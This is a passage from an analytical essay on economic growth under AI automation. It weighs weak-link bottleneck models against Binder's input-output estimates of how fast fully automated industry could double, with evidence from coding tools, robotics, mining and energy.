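Kokotajlo considers the market value of leading AI companies a much better guide than world output, since investors try to anticipate what AI will be worth. But enthusiasm also raises share prices. Yudkowsky pointed out that the values of Tesla and Bitcoin had risen sharply with little effect on housing or steel. Revenue is firmer evidence because customers have paid, though a government that kept its best AI secret would earn no revenue from it.

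Comparing growth in revenue with growth in computing would give a more specific test. By Shulman's rule of thumb, revenue has risen by only about 15% with each doubling of computing. If revenue came closer to doubling each time, and the change lasted, that would suggest AI was taking over many more kinds of work, even while AI companies were still too small to noticeably affect GDP. A chip shortage could also raise revenue, so the test would have to run long enough for manufacturers to catch up with demand.

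## Would some essential work stay with people?

Jones expects some necessary tasks to stay with people for decades and to hold back everything that depends on them. Binder replies that if machines take over all but one task in twenty, the workers they replace can move to the remaining tasks. Production could then grow twentyfold before it needed more workers.

### One task in twenty

Suppose a tractor takes 100 hours of human work to build, and machines can do all but five of them. The same workforce can then build twenty tractors in the time it used to spend on one, provided there are enough machines and materials. A twentyfold rise is about 4.3 doublings. Binder's automated economy doubles about once a year, so it would grow that much in a little over four years. He thinks people will probably have found ways to automate the last tasks by then.

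The weak-link model is compatible with this. Binder describes a large one-time rise in the level of output, and the model's ceiling applies to growth after that. Once everyone has moved to the remaining task, growth depends on people again. If they improve by 0.5% a year, as Jones and Tonetti assume, and their number stays the same, output takes 139 years to double again.

Twentyfold is a cautious figure by Jones and Tonetti's own formula. Binder's argument works even if production needs every task in fixed proportions (an elasticity of substitution of zero). The table shows the results at higher elasticities, assuming that the remaining task makes up 5% of both working hours and costs, and that machines do unlimited amounts of everything else.

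| Elasticity between tasks | Rise in output if nobody moves to the remaining task | Rise in output if everybody does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 20-fold |
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |

The newest study that Jones and Tonetti cite for their preferred elasticity of 0.3 is Young (2025), which used data on American industries. Its estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 is for capital and labour, so they treat it as an upper limit for tasks. The choice of figure matters a great deal if workers can't move, but if they can, it only determines how far above twentyfold output could go.

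How fast the economy grows along the way depends on how long the change takes.

| Years to automate 95% of the work people do now | Average yearly growth if output rises 20-fold |
|---|---|
| 5 | 82% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 25 | 13% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 176 | 1.7% |

The last row uses Jones and Tonetti's estimate of the historical pace, at which machines take over 1.7% of people's remaining tasks each year. At that pace, the twentyfold rise would take 176 years and look like ordinary growth, whereas the same rise within ten years would be an explosion.

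### What Binder's reply requires

The workers who lose their old tasks must be able to do the remaining one. If only a quarter of the workforce can do it, the limit is fivefold instead of twentyfold. Someone who has spent twenty years in an insurance office can't immediately repair chip-making equipment or wire a factory. An American electrician's apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years, about as long as Binder's economy would take to reach the limit. AI that guided new workers step by step might shorten this training a lot, but nobody has shown this on a large scale.

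The one in twenty must also be a share of the hours people work today. By Jones and Tonetti's count, machines already do 81% of tasks in American private business, so one in twenty of all tasks is about a quarter of the tasks people still do. If each of those tasks takes the same number of hours, moving everyone to that quarter would raise output less than fourfold.

Shares of cost can mislead too. Suppose the remaining task accounts for 5% of all wages. If it pays half the average wage, it takes 10% of working hours, and the limit is a tenfold rise. If it pays twice the average, it takes only 2.5% of hours, which seems to allow a fortyfold rise. But work often pays well because few people can do it, in which case most of the freed workers couldn't help.

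These conditions cast more doubt on the exact figure than on the general point. Even a fivefold rise within a decade would mean average growth of 17% a year. The pace of automation matters more, and critics of Jones and Tonetti have also focused on it.

### Is the past pace of automation a good guide?

Jones and Tonetti calibrate their main simulation to the pace of automation since 1950. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts this as a way of measuring past growth but doubts that we can learn much about AI from it. He points out that a growth economist ten years ago would have recognized the basic parts of the model. The data cover decades, but the reasons for expecting something different come from the last three to five years. Some of the numbers the model treats as fixed, such as how much harder ideas become to find, may change once AI helps with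 research.

Coey also objects that, in the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task. Real firms would direct research at whatever was holding them back, because a solution there would be worth the most. This is a reasonable criticism, but a strong incentive does not guarantee a solution. Hospitals and schools have had strong reasons to save labour for decades, and they still employ a great many people.

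Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third way of doing each task, besides ordinary machines and people. Investment in AI would increase their number. Mathematically, a digital worker would be the same as a machine. But a combine harvester takes over a few farm tasks, while a system that learned new jobs as people do could take over hundreds at about the same time. The share of work left to people would then fall much faster than 1.7% a year. Coey has not built this model, and he admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than working them out.

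Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, makes a similar objection. He thinks AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when researchers moved from programs for single tasks to systems that could apply what they had learned to other tasks. He says nearly all his disagreement with Jones is about when robots will match people at general physical work. McCluskey expects this around 2030, and thinks Jones's slower case implies the 2040s or later. Once robots can do this work, he argues, the elasticity would no longer matter much, because the remaining weak links would be things like energy rather than human labour.

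Part of McCluskey's evidence is METR's finding that AI can complete longer and longer computer tasks. He assumes that the pattern will carry over to physical work. So the critics have good reasons to doubt that the old pace will continue, but they have no measurement of the new one.

Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, based on the computer industry, partly addresses the criticism. But at its starting pace of about 4% a year, automating 95% of people's remaining tasks would take 75 years, though the pace rises during the simulation. Neither simulation covers the case the critics have in mind, in which a general-purpose machine worker arrives within a decade or so.

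The last tasks could also take a long time to automate for reasons unrelated to past trends. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) starts from the fact that AI learns from data, much of which firms produce in their ordinary work. Self-driving cars, for example, collect data about driving. In the paper's model, machines get better at a task as data about it accumulate, but each addition helps less than the one before. If the stock of machines stays fixed, people's share of tasks falls according to a power law, so each halving takes longer than the last. The share might halve between years 10 and 20, for instance, and then take until year 40 to halve again.

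In this model, machines could do the last tasks, but people keep doing them because the machines are worth more elsewhere. When Farboodi and colleagues let the economy build more machines, however, growth explodes. The long tail is therefore weak evidence against Binder, whose argument is about an economy that keeps adding machines.

### Work that people keep without slowing growth

People might also keep many jobs that do not limit growth. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, separates "bottleneck" work from "supplementary" work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science, must expand for output to keep growing. If it doesn't, its value rises without limit. Output can grow forever without more supplementary work, whose price stays within bounds. He suggests that crafts, hospitality and academic economics may be supplementary.

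In Restrepo's model, either people or computers can do each task:

X = L + Q/α

X is how much of the task gets done, L is human labour, Q is computing, and α is how much computing it takes to replace one unit of human work. He assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every task, including physical and social ones, and that total computing grows without limit.

Computers therefore end up doing all the bottleneck work. Suppose only people did one of these tasks. As computing grew, the economy would do more and more of everything else, so the human task would become scarcer and more valuable. Eventually it would be worth automating, however much computing that took. People could still do it alongside machines, but the task would no longer depend on them.

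Once that has happened, and if all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

where H is human work measured by the computing it saves, and A is how much output a unit of computing produces. Labour and computing no longer multiply each other, as they do in the Cobb–Douglas formula. They simply add up, so as Q grows, H becomes a negligible part of the total. Output grows as fast as computing does. People still earn wages, but never more than it would cost to replace them with computers, and their share of total income falls towards zero.

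If computers also do the research, output grows 1 + 1/β times as fast as computing, where β is Bloom and colleagues' measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3 and computing grows by 30% a year, output grows by about 40% a year. Growth stays steady rather than exploding only because Restrepo assumes that computing grows at a steady rate. He doesn't model an economy that builds computers faster as it gets richer.

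His results describe where the economy ends up, which could be a long way off. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at 10^21 calculations a second, based on an estimate for early 2023, and a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. On those figures, all the world's computers could have replaced only 1,000 to 100,000 people, even with software that made perfect use of them. Capacity has grown since then, and most jobs may not need a whole brain's worth of computing. But people could know how to automate a task years before they have enough computing to do it everywhere.

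In *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) argue that he doesn't need to assume computers can do every task, only that they can do enough of them for output to keep growing. If the economy can grow without more human sport, for example, computers don't need to be able to replace athletes.

Thompson and colleagues are less comfortable with the assumption that computing will keep growing. The price-performance of ordinary processors improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. The graphics chips used for AI kept improving for longer, though they face the same physical limits. Thompson and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of tasks that computer vision could already do. It found that people would remain cheaper in many cases for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. That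 study predates today's general-purpose systems, so its timing may be out of date, but it is still a useful reminder that firms don't automate every task they can.

### If physical work resists automation

Restrepo's model treats physical work like any other work, assuming that computers will control whatever machinery it requires. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) drops this assumption and supposes that replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of mental work (10^21 calculations instead of 10^14). In his example, computing grows by about 22% a year, and computers become able to do all the mental work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92.

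Bara describes these numbers as rough estimates, and the dates depend heavily on how fast computing grows. If computing doubled every year, the wait for physical work would fall from 92 years to about 27. The example also has the equivalent of only half a million full-time workers, so its dates don't apply to the real economy.

He also considers what happens if some essential physical task can never be automated. People would then keep a fixed share of income, half in his example, because he uses a Cobb–Douglas formula, where the elasticity of substitution is one. In that formula the human task slows growth without stopping it. If computing grew by 20% a year while the number of workers and their productivity stayed the same, output would still grow by 10% a year.

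With an elasticity below one, by contrast, output would approach a ceiling, and nearly all income would go to the people doing the physical task, as in the cost disease. So if some work always needs people, rapid growth could continue or end, depending on how well other things can make up for a shortage of that work.

### Making goods and looking after people

Many of the jobs that seem hardest to automate are personal services, such as teaching the kindergarten class on Jones and Tonetti's list. Binder argues that these services are irrelevant to how fast automated industry can grow, because a factory staffed by robots needs construction, machining and assembly, but not childcare. He doesn't deny that such services will become expensive, or that we may want people to keep doing them.

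This seems right for babysitting and most medical care. It is less clear for lawyers, another of his examples, because firms need contracts and permission to build. Wiring an old building, which is on the same list as the kindergarten, is similar to work that industry needs, although a new factory designed for robots might be easier for them to wire. Only the weak links in industry's own supply chain matter for industrial growth, and there are far fewer of those than jobs people may keep.

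Personal services matter a great deal for total consumption. Suppose they take half of all spending and half of all workers, and the elasticity of substitution between services and goods is 0.5. If goods became unlimited while the amount of services stayed the same, total consumption would only double. If everyone who used to make goods also moved into services and was equally good at the work, total consumption would quadruple at most, however fast factory output grew.

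Services may also take a growing share of spending. Thompson and colleagues point out that as people get richer, they spend more of their income on things like health care, education and entertainment. The same change in tastes holds down measured growth in Trammell's example of food and string quartets. Jones may therefore be right that human work will limit growth in living standards, while Binder is right that it will not limit the production of steel, robots or weapons.

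### What happened when AI began to write code

Software is the best place to look for weak links in practice, because AI now does much of one step while people still do many of the others. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who began using AI tools with developers from the same week a year earlier who had been about equally active over the previous twelve weeks. They chose the earlier group because developers from the same year might have been using AI privately.

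The table shows activity about five to seven months after developers adopted the tools, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been. It combines the effects of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
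| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

The closer a measure is to finished software, the smaller the gain. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human work at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They fitted a simple model, which they call highly stylised, to the results for autocomplete and got an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. That is close to Jones and Tonetti's 0.3. It suggests that the stages are complements, but with a model this simple and data from one industry, it shouldn't be taken as a measurement for the whole economy.

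The 180% rise in commits and the 30% rise in releases are also not quite comparable. The first figure includes commits by agents that work alone, but the second leaves these agents out because they can't publish releases themselves. Without their commits, the first figure falls to about 145%. The combined figures also add up effects measured on different groups of developers. And a release can contain two improvements or two hundred, so the number of releases is a crude measure of how much software people produce.

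Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern in app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. Yet each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them. Neither explanation means that machines failed to do a necessary task. If people don't want many more apps, automating every remaining step wouldn't help.

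The study is not a randomised experiment, and developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at two tools without AI. Activity rose briefly after developers adopted them, but the lasting effect on commits was zero for one and 23% for the other, far below the effect of AI agents. The study's data exclude most software that companies write for their own use.

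In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one such company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21.

AI probably did not cause the whole increase. He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after adopting AI with how output changed over the same months for others at the company whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is a 46% gain. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The company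 was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limits on how much developers could use, so gains elsewhere may well be smaller.

The company's experience with code review bears directly on Binder's reply. Its pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers rose by half. Some workers did move towards the bottleneck, but far too few to keep up, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company closed most of the gap by automating review as well. The share of changes that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Human reviewers also approved more changes without comment.

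The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which suggests that quality didn't collapse. But this measure misses many faults, and He and colleagues had no data on how useful the added code was. The company's experience shows that people can automate a bottleneck soon after it appears, at least when the next task is also done on a computer. Demirer and colleagues likewise found that newer agents raised output at later stages by more than faster code-writing alone would explain.

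### Robots outside demonstrations

Physical work is a harder test, but Binder argues that any AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require understanding space and movement. He also thinks existing hardware is good enough, since people already do skilled work with simple equipment and a capable AI should be able to do the same. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and have used similar machines for surgery and underwater construction. Amputees farm and weld with two-fingered hooks that have no sense of touch.

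The examples show that good control can make up for crude hands. But Binder acknowledges that remote control was worth using only where a person could not be present. An employer choosing between a robot and an available person also cares about speed, cost and how often the machine fails. A surgeon's robot works in a prepared room with staff around it, which is very different from an old house with unlabelled wires.

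More recent progress comes from training AI on recordings of people operating robots. Binder reports that such systems can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. This is an advance over industrial arms, which engineers had to program one movement at a time. But each task is a single skill, and folding one pile of laundry does not show that a robot could run a laundry for a month.

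Binder and McCluskey both expect robots to do general physical work, but they disagree about what is missing. Binder considers the hardware adequate and says machines have lacked an intelligence to control them. McCluskey thinks that the software mainly needs more computing and data, and that ordinary hardware engineering is now the main constraint. Neither gives figures for how long a robot can work in an ordinary factory, building site or home before a person has to step in.

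## How fast could automated industry copy itself?

If robots could do all physical work reliably, growth would depend on how quickly factories, mines and power plants could build more of themselves. Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, calculated from official accounts of American industry that output could double in about a year, assuming full automation but no other new technology. This avoids guessing what AI might invent, but it uses accounts of today's industry to describe one without workers.

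### Output, wear and new capital

An input-output table is a grid with a row and a column for every industry. The column for aluminium smelting lists what smelters buy in a year from power companies, mines and other industries. Dividing each purchase by the value of the aluminium produced that year gives the amount of each input needed for one dollar's worth. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment that each industry owns.

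Firms use up some goods as intermediate inputs, such as the steel in a car. Other goods replace worn-out capital or add to the capital stock. If nobody consumes anything and there is no foreign trade, these are the only uses:

output = intermediate inputs + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital

If every industry grows at the same rate g, the new capital each year is g times the existing capital stock.

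Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines, and labour is free. Making a dollar's worth of machines takes $0.30 of steel. The machine industry needs $1.00 of machines to produce a dollar of output a year, and the steel industry needs $1.50. A tenth of all machines wear out every year.

| | Machine industry | Steel industry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per year | $100 | $30 | |
| Machines it needs | $100 | $45 | $145 |
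| Machines that wear out each year | $10 | $4.50 | $14.50 |

The machine industry uses all the steel. Of the $100 of new machines, $14.50 replace worn-out ones and $85.50 add to a stock of $145, so the stock grows by 59%. As a formula,

g = 1/1.45 − 0.1 = 0.59

New machines start making more machines immediately, so growth compounds continuously. The economy doubles in 0.693/0.59, or 1.2, years and grows 80% in one year. All of Binder's growth rates are continuous.

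Counting only the machine industry's own equipment, and leaving out the steel industry's, would give a growth rate of 0.90 instead of 0.59. Payback times for robots and chips can mislead in the same way if they leave out the equipment used by supplying industries.

With hundreds of industries, the balance becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x is the list of every industry's output. A holds the recipes for intermediate inputs, B the capital that each industry needs, and D the yearly replacement of that capital. The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the 1930s how to find the highest g that such an economy can sustain. It requires one particular mix of industries, in which all of them grow at the same rate. In the example, that mix is $30 of steel for every $100 of machines.

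### What the American data give

Binder used the American tables for 2017, the most recent detailed set. They cover 402 industries, and he kept the 398 that they also list as products. Private firms in these industries owned equipment and structures worth about $27 trillion. He added about $7 trillion for the public roads, water systems and power plants that firms depend on.

The next table shows the maximum growth rate as he adds each correction. It uses his 9 May 2026 revision, which has more realistic robots and computers and somewhat slower growth.

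| | Plants run as now | Full use of existing shifts | Round the clock, with stops for maintenance | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With higher mining and energy costs | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| With more consumption | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

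An annual growth rate of 0.61 means a doubling in 1.1 years. Binder thinks a robot economy would operate between the last two columns. Before accounting for consumption, that gives a rate of 0.59 to 0.95, or a doubling every 9 to 14 months.

Running plants for longer hours raises growth considerably because the same plant produces more. In the two-good example, running every plant twice as long would halve the number of machines needed and raise growth from 0.59 to 1.28. Binder took the possible gains for factories from a Census Bureau survey of how much plants could produce in an emergency.

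The gains are less certain in construction, the largest industry in his fast-growing economy. Construction crews work about 40 hours a week, so in his last column he assumes that the same cranes and excavators can do more than four times as much work. He also assumes that machines wear out at the same speed however much people use them. If wear rose in proportion to output, growth with free labour would be about 0.025 lower in the round-the-clock case and 0.09 lower in the last column, which would not change the overall result.

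An economy growing this fast would make very different things from today's.

| Industry | Share of output now | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | close to zero | 1.4% |
| Data centres for AI workers | not listed | 0.5% |

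These shares are only a rough guide because they use 2017 prices, which would change completely. Binder's rates apply once industry has this mix, which would take several years to reach from today's economy.

### The cost of robots and computing

Binder replaces each industry's workers with robot bodies for physical work and computing for both physical and mental work. He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and works almost continuously, covering the hours of about four full-time employees. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power equipment. He estimates it could do the thinking of about 130 workers.

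On these assumptions, machine labour is cheap. Including its cost lowers growth from 0.61 to 0.56 a year if plants keep their current operating hours. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, growth would fall to 0.33 a year, which means doubling every 2.1 years. Running plants round the clock would raise that to 0.46 a year.

The expensive case deserves more attention than Binder gives it. He says humanoid robots cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a price of $300,000 is close to what buyers pay for some of them now. In August, Binder wrote that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, which is hard to reconcile with his own revised figures, where it cuts growth by about 40%. He argues reasonably that prices will fall, because robots use many of the same parts as cars and today's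 models come from small production runs. Smaller humanoids already sell for much less, but the low price would have to apply to robots that can replace skilled workers.

The amount of computing needed is even harder to estimate. Binder relies on an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, and plausible values span a factor of 10,000. Posting as djbinder, he accepted in a reply to a reader that growth could be considerably slower if computing cost a thousand times more, but he expected the cost to fall quickly.

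### Mines, fuel and electricity

Rapid growth would use up the best mineral deposits first. As the metal content of ore falls, miners have to dig and crush more rock for each tonne of metal. Among the common metals, this matters most for copper. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the average copper content of mined ore fell from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. Doubling the world's capital stock would require mining about as much copper again as people have ever mined. Each tonne would then require 1.4 times as much equipment as it does today, or about 3.3 times as much if the capital stock were ten times as large.

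Even so, scarcer metals would lower growth by only about 0.02, because mining is a small part of the supply chain and iron, the main metal, is plentiful. Aluminium could also replace copper in many uses, including most power lines. Binder's estimate assumes the materials stay the same, so it probably exaggerates this slowdown.

Oil is a more serious problem. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Building a second capital stock as large as today's would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. An economy five times as large would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion, more than remains. Gas would last longer and coal much longer, but burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate.

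Binder therefore also calculated growth for economies that run on electricity. The rates below assume round-the-clock operation and include the cost of robots and computing, but leave out construction delays.

| Energy supply | Maximum growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels as now | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Solar without batteries, at expected 2030 costs | 0.68 | 1.0 years |
| Wind, at expected 2030 costs | 0.65 | 1.1 years |
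| Fossil fuels, if oil and gas need five times as much capital | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Nuclear, at expected 2030 costs | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, at expected 2030 costs | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, at 2023 costs | 0.37 | 1.9 years |

The main results include a much smaller correction for energy than most of these cases imply. Binder doubles the capital that mining, oil and gas need, which lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.70, and says this covers both poorer ore and the switch to renewable power. But growth in the nuclear and battery cases is 0.50 or lower even before counting construction delays. Growth is higher with wind and solar without storage, but they can't supply power whenever a factory needs it, and four hours of batteries won't last through a night.

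His range of 0.59 to 0.95 therefore fits an economy that keeps burning fossil fuels much better than one that gives them up. In August, Binder estimated that at today's costs an electrified economy would take closer to two years than one to double.

### Waiting for factories, and spending on people

The delays in the fourth row of results slow growth because steel and concrete in a half-built factory produce nothing. Suppose machines in the two-good example take half a year to deliver and install. By the time a machine starts work, the economy is larger than when its makers built it, so the machine adds proportionately less. The balance becomes

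(g + 0.1) × 1.45 × e^(0.5g) = 1

where e is about 2.718. Growth falls from 0.59 to 0.45, and the doubling time rises from 1.2 to 1.5 years. Faster growth makes the same delay more costly.

Binder assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings and other structures. Builders add materials gradually, so an average delay of six months corresponds to about a year of construction. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. An average delay of two years for structures would lower round-the-clock growth to about 0.48, before the correction for mining and energy. Slow construction alone would therefore not bring back doubling times of decades.

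Consumption is a choice rather than a physical limit. Binder estimates how much people would reinvest with a standard economic formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

actual growth = (maximum growth − ρ) / η

Here ρ measures how much people prefer consumption now to consumption later, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. Binder's results fit a ρ of 0.10 and an η of 1.5. If the maximum is 0.95, for example, actual growth is (0.95 − 0.10)/1.5, or 0.57. In the round-the-clock case, growth falls from 0.59 to 0.32, which is a doubling every 2.2 years.

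In these results, people still reinvest more than half of what remains after replacing worn-out capital. If they reinvested a fifth, growth in the round-the-clock case would be about 0.12 a year, and output would take six years to double. Binder expects competition between firms and between countries to keep reinvestment high. That is plausible where military strength is at stake, but any formula based on ordinary saving is a poor guide to an economy in which capital earns 60% a year.

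### How far to trust the calculation

Input-output tables have predicted industrial needs accurately in the past. In 1945 the economist Wassily Leontief, who developed the method in the 1930s, used his tables to forecast how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that his forecast was within a couple of percentage points. But production methods changed much less in those five years than they would under full automation.

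Measuring physical goods in dollars causes less trouble than one might expect. If the price of steel doubled for everyone, recorded output and purchases of steel would both double, and the growth rate would stay the same. Averaging goods within each category is a problem, because an essential chipmaking machine may be much harder to produce than other machinery in its category.

Chip-making is the most important example of a possible bottleneck that broad categories could obscure. *The AI Industrial Explosion* has purchase data for 398 categories but total capital data for only about 70 broader groups. It therefore assigns chip plants the same capital per dollar of output as the rest of electronics, although they are among the most expensive factories in the world. A reader suggested that doubling production of the most advanced chips could be the main obstacle to doubling everything else.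 Binder, writing as djbinder, replied that chips are a small part of the capital needed and that building more chip plants could make up for long construction times. He conceded that a problem could be hidden inside a larger category and that he had not looked into it in detail.

His reply shows that chips would not cost too much, but not that the industry could expand that quickly. Doubling every year would also require doubling production of lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and of all their specialised parts. But a shortage of the best chips would matter less if robots could use older ones.

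The calculation treats the United States as a closed economy, but American firms import many of their most advanced chips from Taiwan, so American tables may be a poor guide to a country that had to make everything itself. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser data for 18 rich countries. The results ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and averaged 0.54, excluding Ireland and Britain, whose data he considers unreliable. The coarser data also gave 0.54 for the United States, compared with 0.61 from the detailed tables. So the result doesn't depend on something peculiar to American industry, but the 18 countries didn't include Taiwan or South Korea, the two leading makers of advanced chips.

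Binder attributes the lower American figure to the coarser categories. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which uses 71 sectors, likewise gets a lower figure for free labour, 0.57 instead of 0.61. Finer data might therefore raise the estimate, unless they also revealed a product whose output is very hard to expand.

The calculation could also overstate the growth rate by undervaluing existing capital. Binder uses official figures that subtract depreciation, so a twenty-year-old factory may be counted at half its replacement cost but still produce nearly as much as a new one. Anyone who wanted to add the same capacity would have to pay the full price. The figures also leave out inventories and land.

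Binder also says that he wrote the appendices with a lot of help from AI and that they are less polished than the main text. His method is open enough for others to check, and the error from any one input is probably smaller than the difference between a doubling time of one year and one of twenty. So the evidence is much stronger for fast growth after full automation than for a doubling time of exactly one year.

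A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), correctly objected that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The calculation assumes machines that can do all the work, and input-output tables contain no information about when, or whether, anyone will build them.

### Better production methods

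The estimate is probably too low because it assumes that production methods stay as they were in 2017. American firms chose those methods when labour was expensive, interest rates were low and people had to be present. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asks how fast the economy could grow if firms chose again, using only methods that exist or once existed.

An automated mine needs no offices, payroll department or staff meals. Machines could also be lighter and less durable. A machine that lasts thirty years makes sense today, but in an economy that doubled every year, it would be a negligible part of the capital stock for almost all of its working life. Making cheaper machines that wore out sooner would free resources to build more of them now.

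Better management could help too. The best tenth of American plants produce at least 50% more than the average from the same inputs, and Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of that gap. Finally, cheap robot labour could replace expensive labour-saving equipment. The next table gives his results for round-the-clock operation and construction as fast as today's best examples.

| Production methods | Maximum growth rate | Doubling time |
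|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without offices and other things only people need | 0.88 | 9 months |
| Also with better management, less durable capital and more robot labour | 1.28 to 1.41 | about 6 months |
| Best methods from five years between 1947 and 2017, for goods that are easy to compare, without things only people need | 1.12 | 7 months |
| The same for more goods, with better management and less durable capital | 1.69 to 1.84 | about 5 months |

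Binder's central estimate is 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months. He is most confident about removing offices and similar costs, and that step looks sound. The figures for less durable capital are much weaker, because some of them come from an AI system's judgement, rather than measurements, of how far each kind of equipment could be simplified. The results also leave out scarcer resources and consumption. They give good reason to think industry could copy itself faster than 2017 methods allow, but a doubling every five months is speculative.

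A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* proposed making everything smaller, because many industrial processes run about five times as fast when the equipment is a fifth of the size. From this, the reader estimated a doubling time of five weeks for a miniature machine shop, which could later make full-sized goods. But ovens and electric motors don't speed up this way, and the estimate leaves out the mines, power plants and chip factories that the shop depends on.

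### Would growth keep speeding up?

If Forethought is right, the robot population would double only one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If a robot and its share of the factory cost half as much to make, the same resources would produce twice as many robots, and the population would double in half the time.

Suppose the first doubling takes a year, and the growth rate doubles after every k doublings. The first k doublings take k years, the next k take half as long, and so on, so the total time is

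k × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2k years

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Years until there are 1,000 times as many robots | Years until the formula gives infinite robots |
|---|---|---|
| Growth never speeds up | 10 | never |
| 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 6 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2 |

The number of robots can't become infinite, so something must slow the process down before then. The useful part of the calculation is the middle column, where the first thousandfold increase would take noticeably less than ten years even with quite slow learning.

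Cheaper robots alone would not halve the time the economy takes to double. Robots make up 1.4% of output in Binder's fast-growing economy, and making both robots and computing free would raise growth only from 0.56 to 0.61 if plants ran as they do now. For the whole economy to double in half the time, buildings, machinery, metals and power plants would also have to need about half as much capital. Some of these improve slowly. Lafond and his colleagues estimate that cumulative aluminium production has to double almost five times for aluminium's cost to halve.

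Lower costs also don't necessarily mean faster copying. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder applied his method to American tables going back to 1947. Many goods became much cheaper over those seventy years, but the maximum growth rate with free labour fell by more than half. Firms had bought more and more machinery to save on workers, so each unit of output needed more capital. With cheap robot labour, they would have good reason to economise on capital instead. Nobody has yet measured how quickly experience would help them do so, and ordinary experience curves don't show this because they track total cost.

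Delays would also matter more. Suppose an economy with a single good could grow at 0.8 a year without delay. If capital takes half a year to come into use, the economy grows at 0.59. Making capital ten times as productive would then raise growth to 2.4, about four times as fast. Once output doubles every few months, much of any further increase in growth has to come from building and delivering things sooner.

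AI might find ways to do that too, and Binder's calculation leaves out research. So some acceleration after the first few doublings seems likely if machines can do all the work, including research. The range of one to five doublings is a reasonable guess about robots, but it doesn't describe the whole economy.

### Lessons from living things

Plants and animals show how fast matter can copy itself. Duckweed, Shulman's example, doubles in a couple of days. A commenter on Forethought's note uses it to argue that no law of physics requires a solar panel to take a year, rather than a day or two, to generate as much energy as was used to make it.

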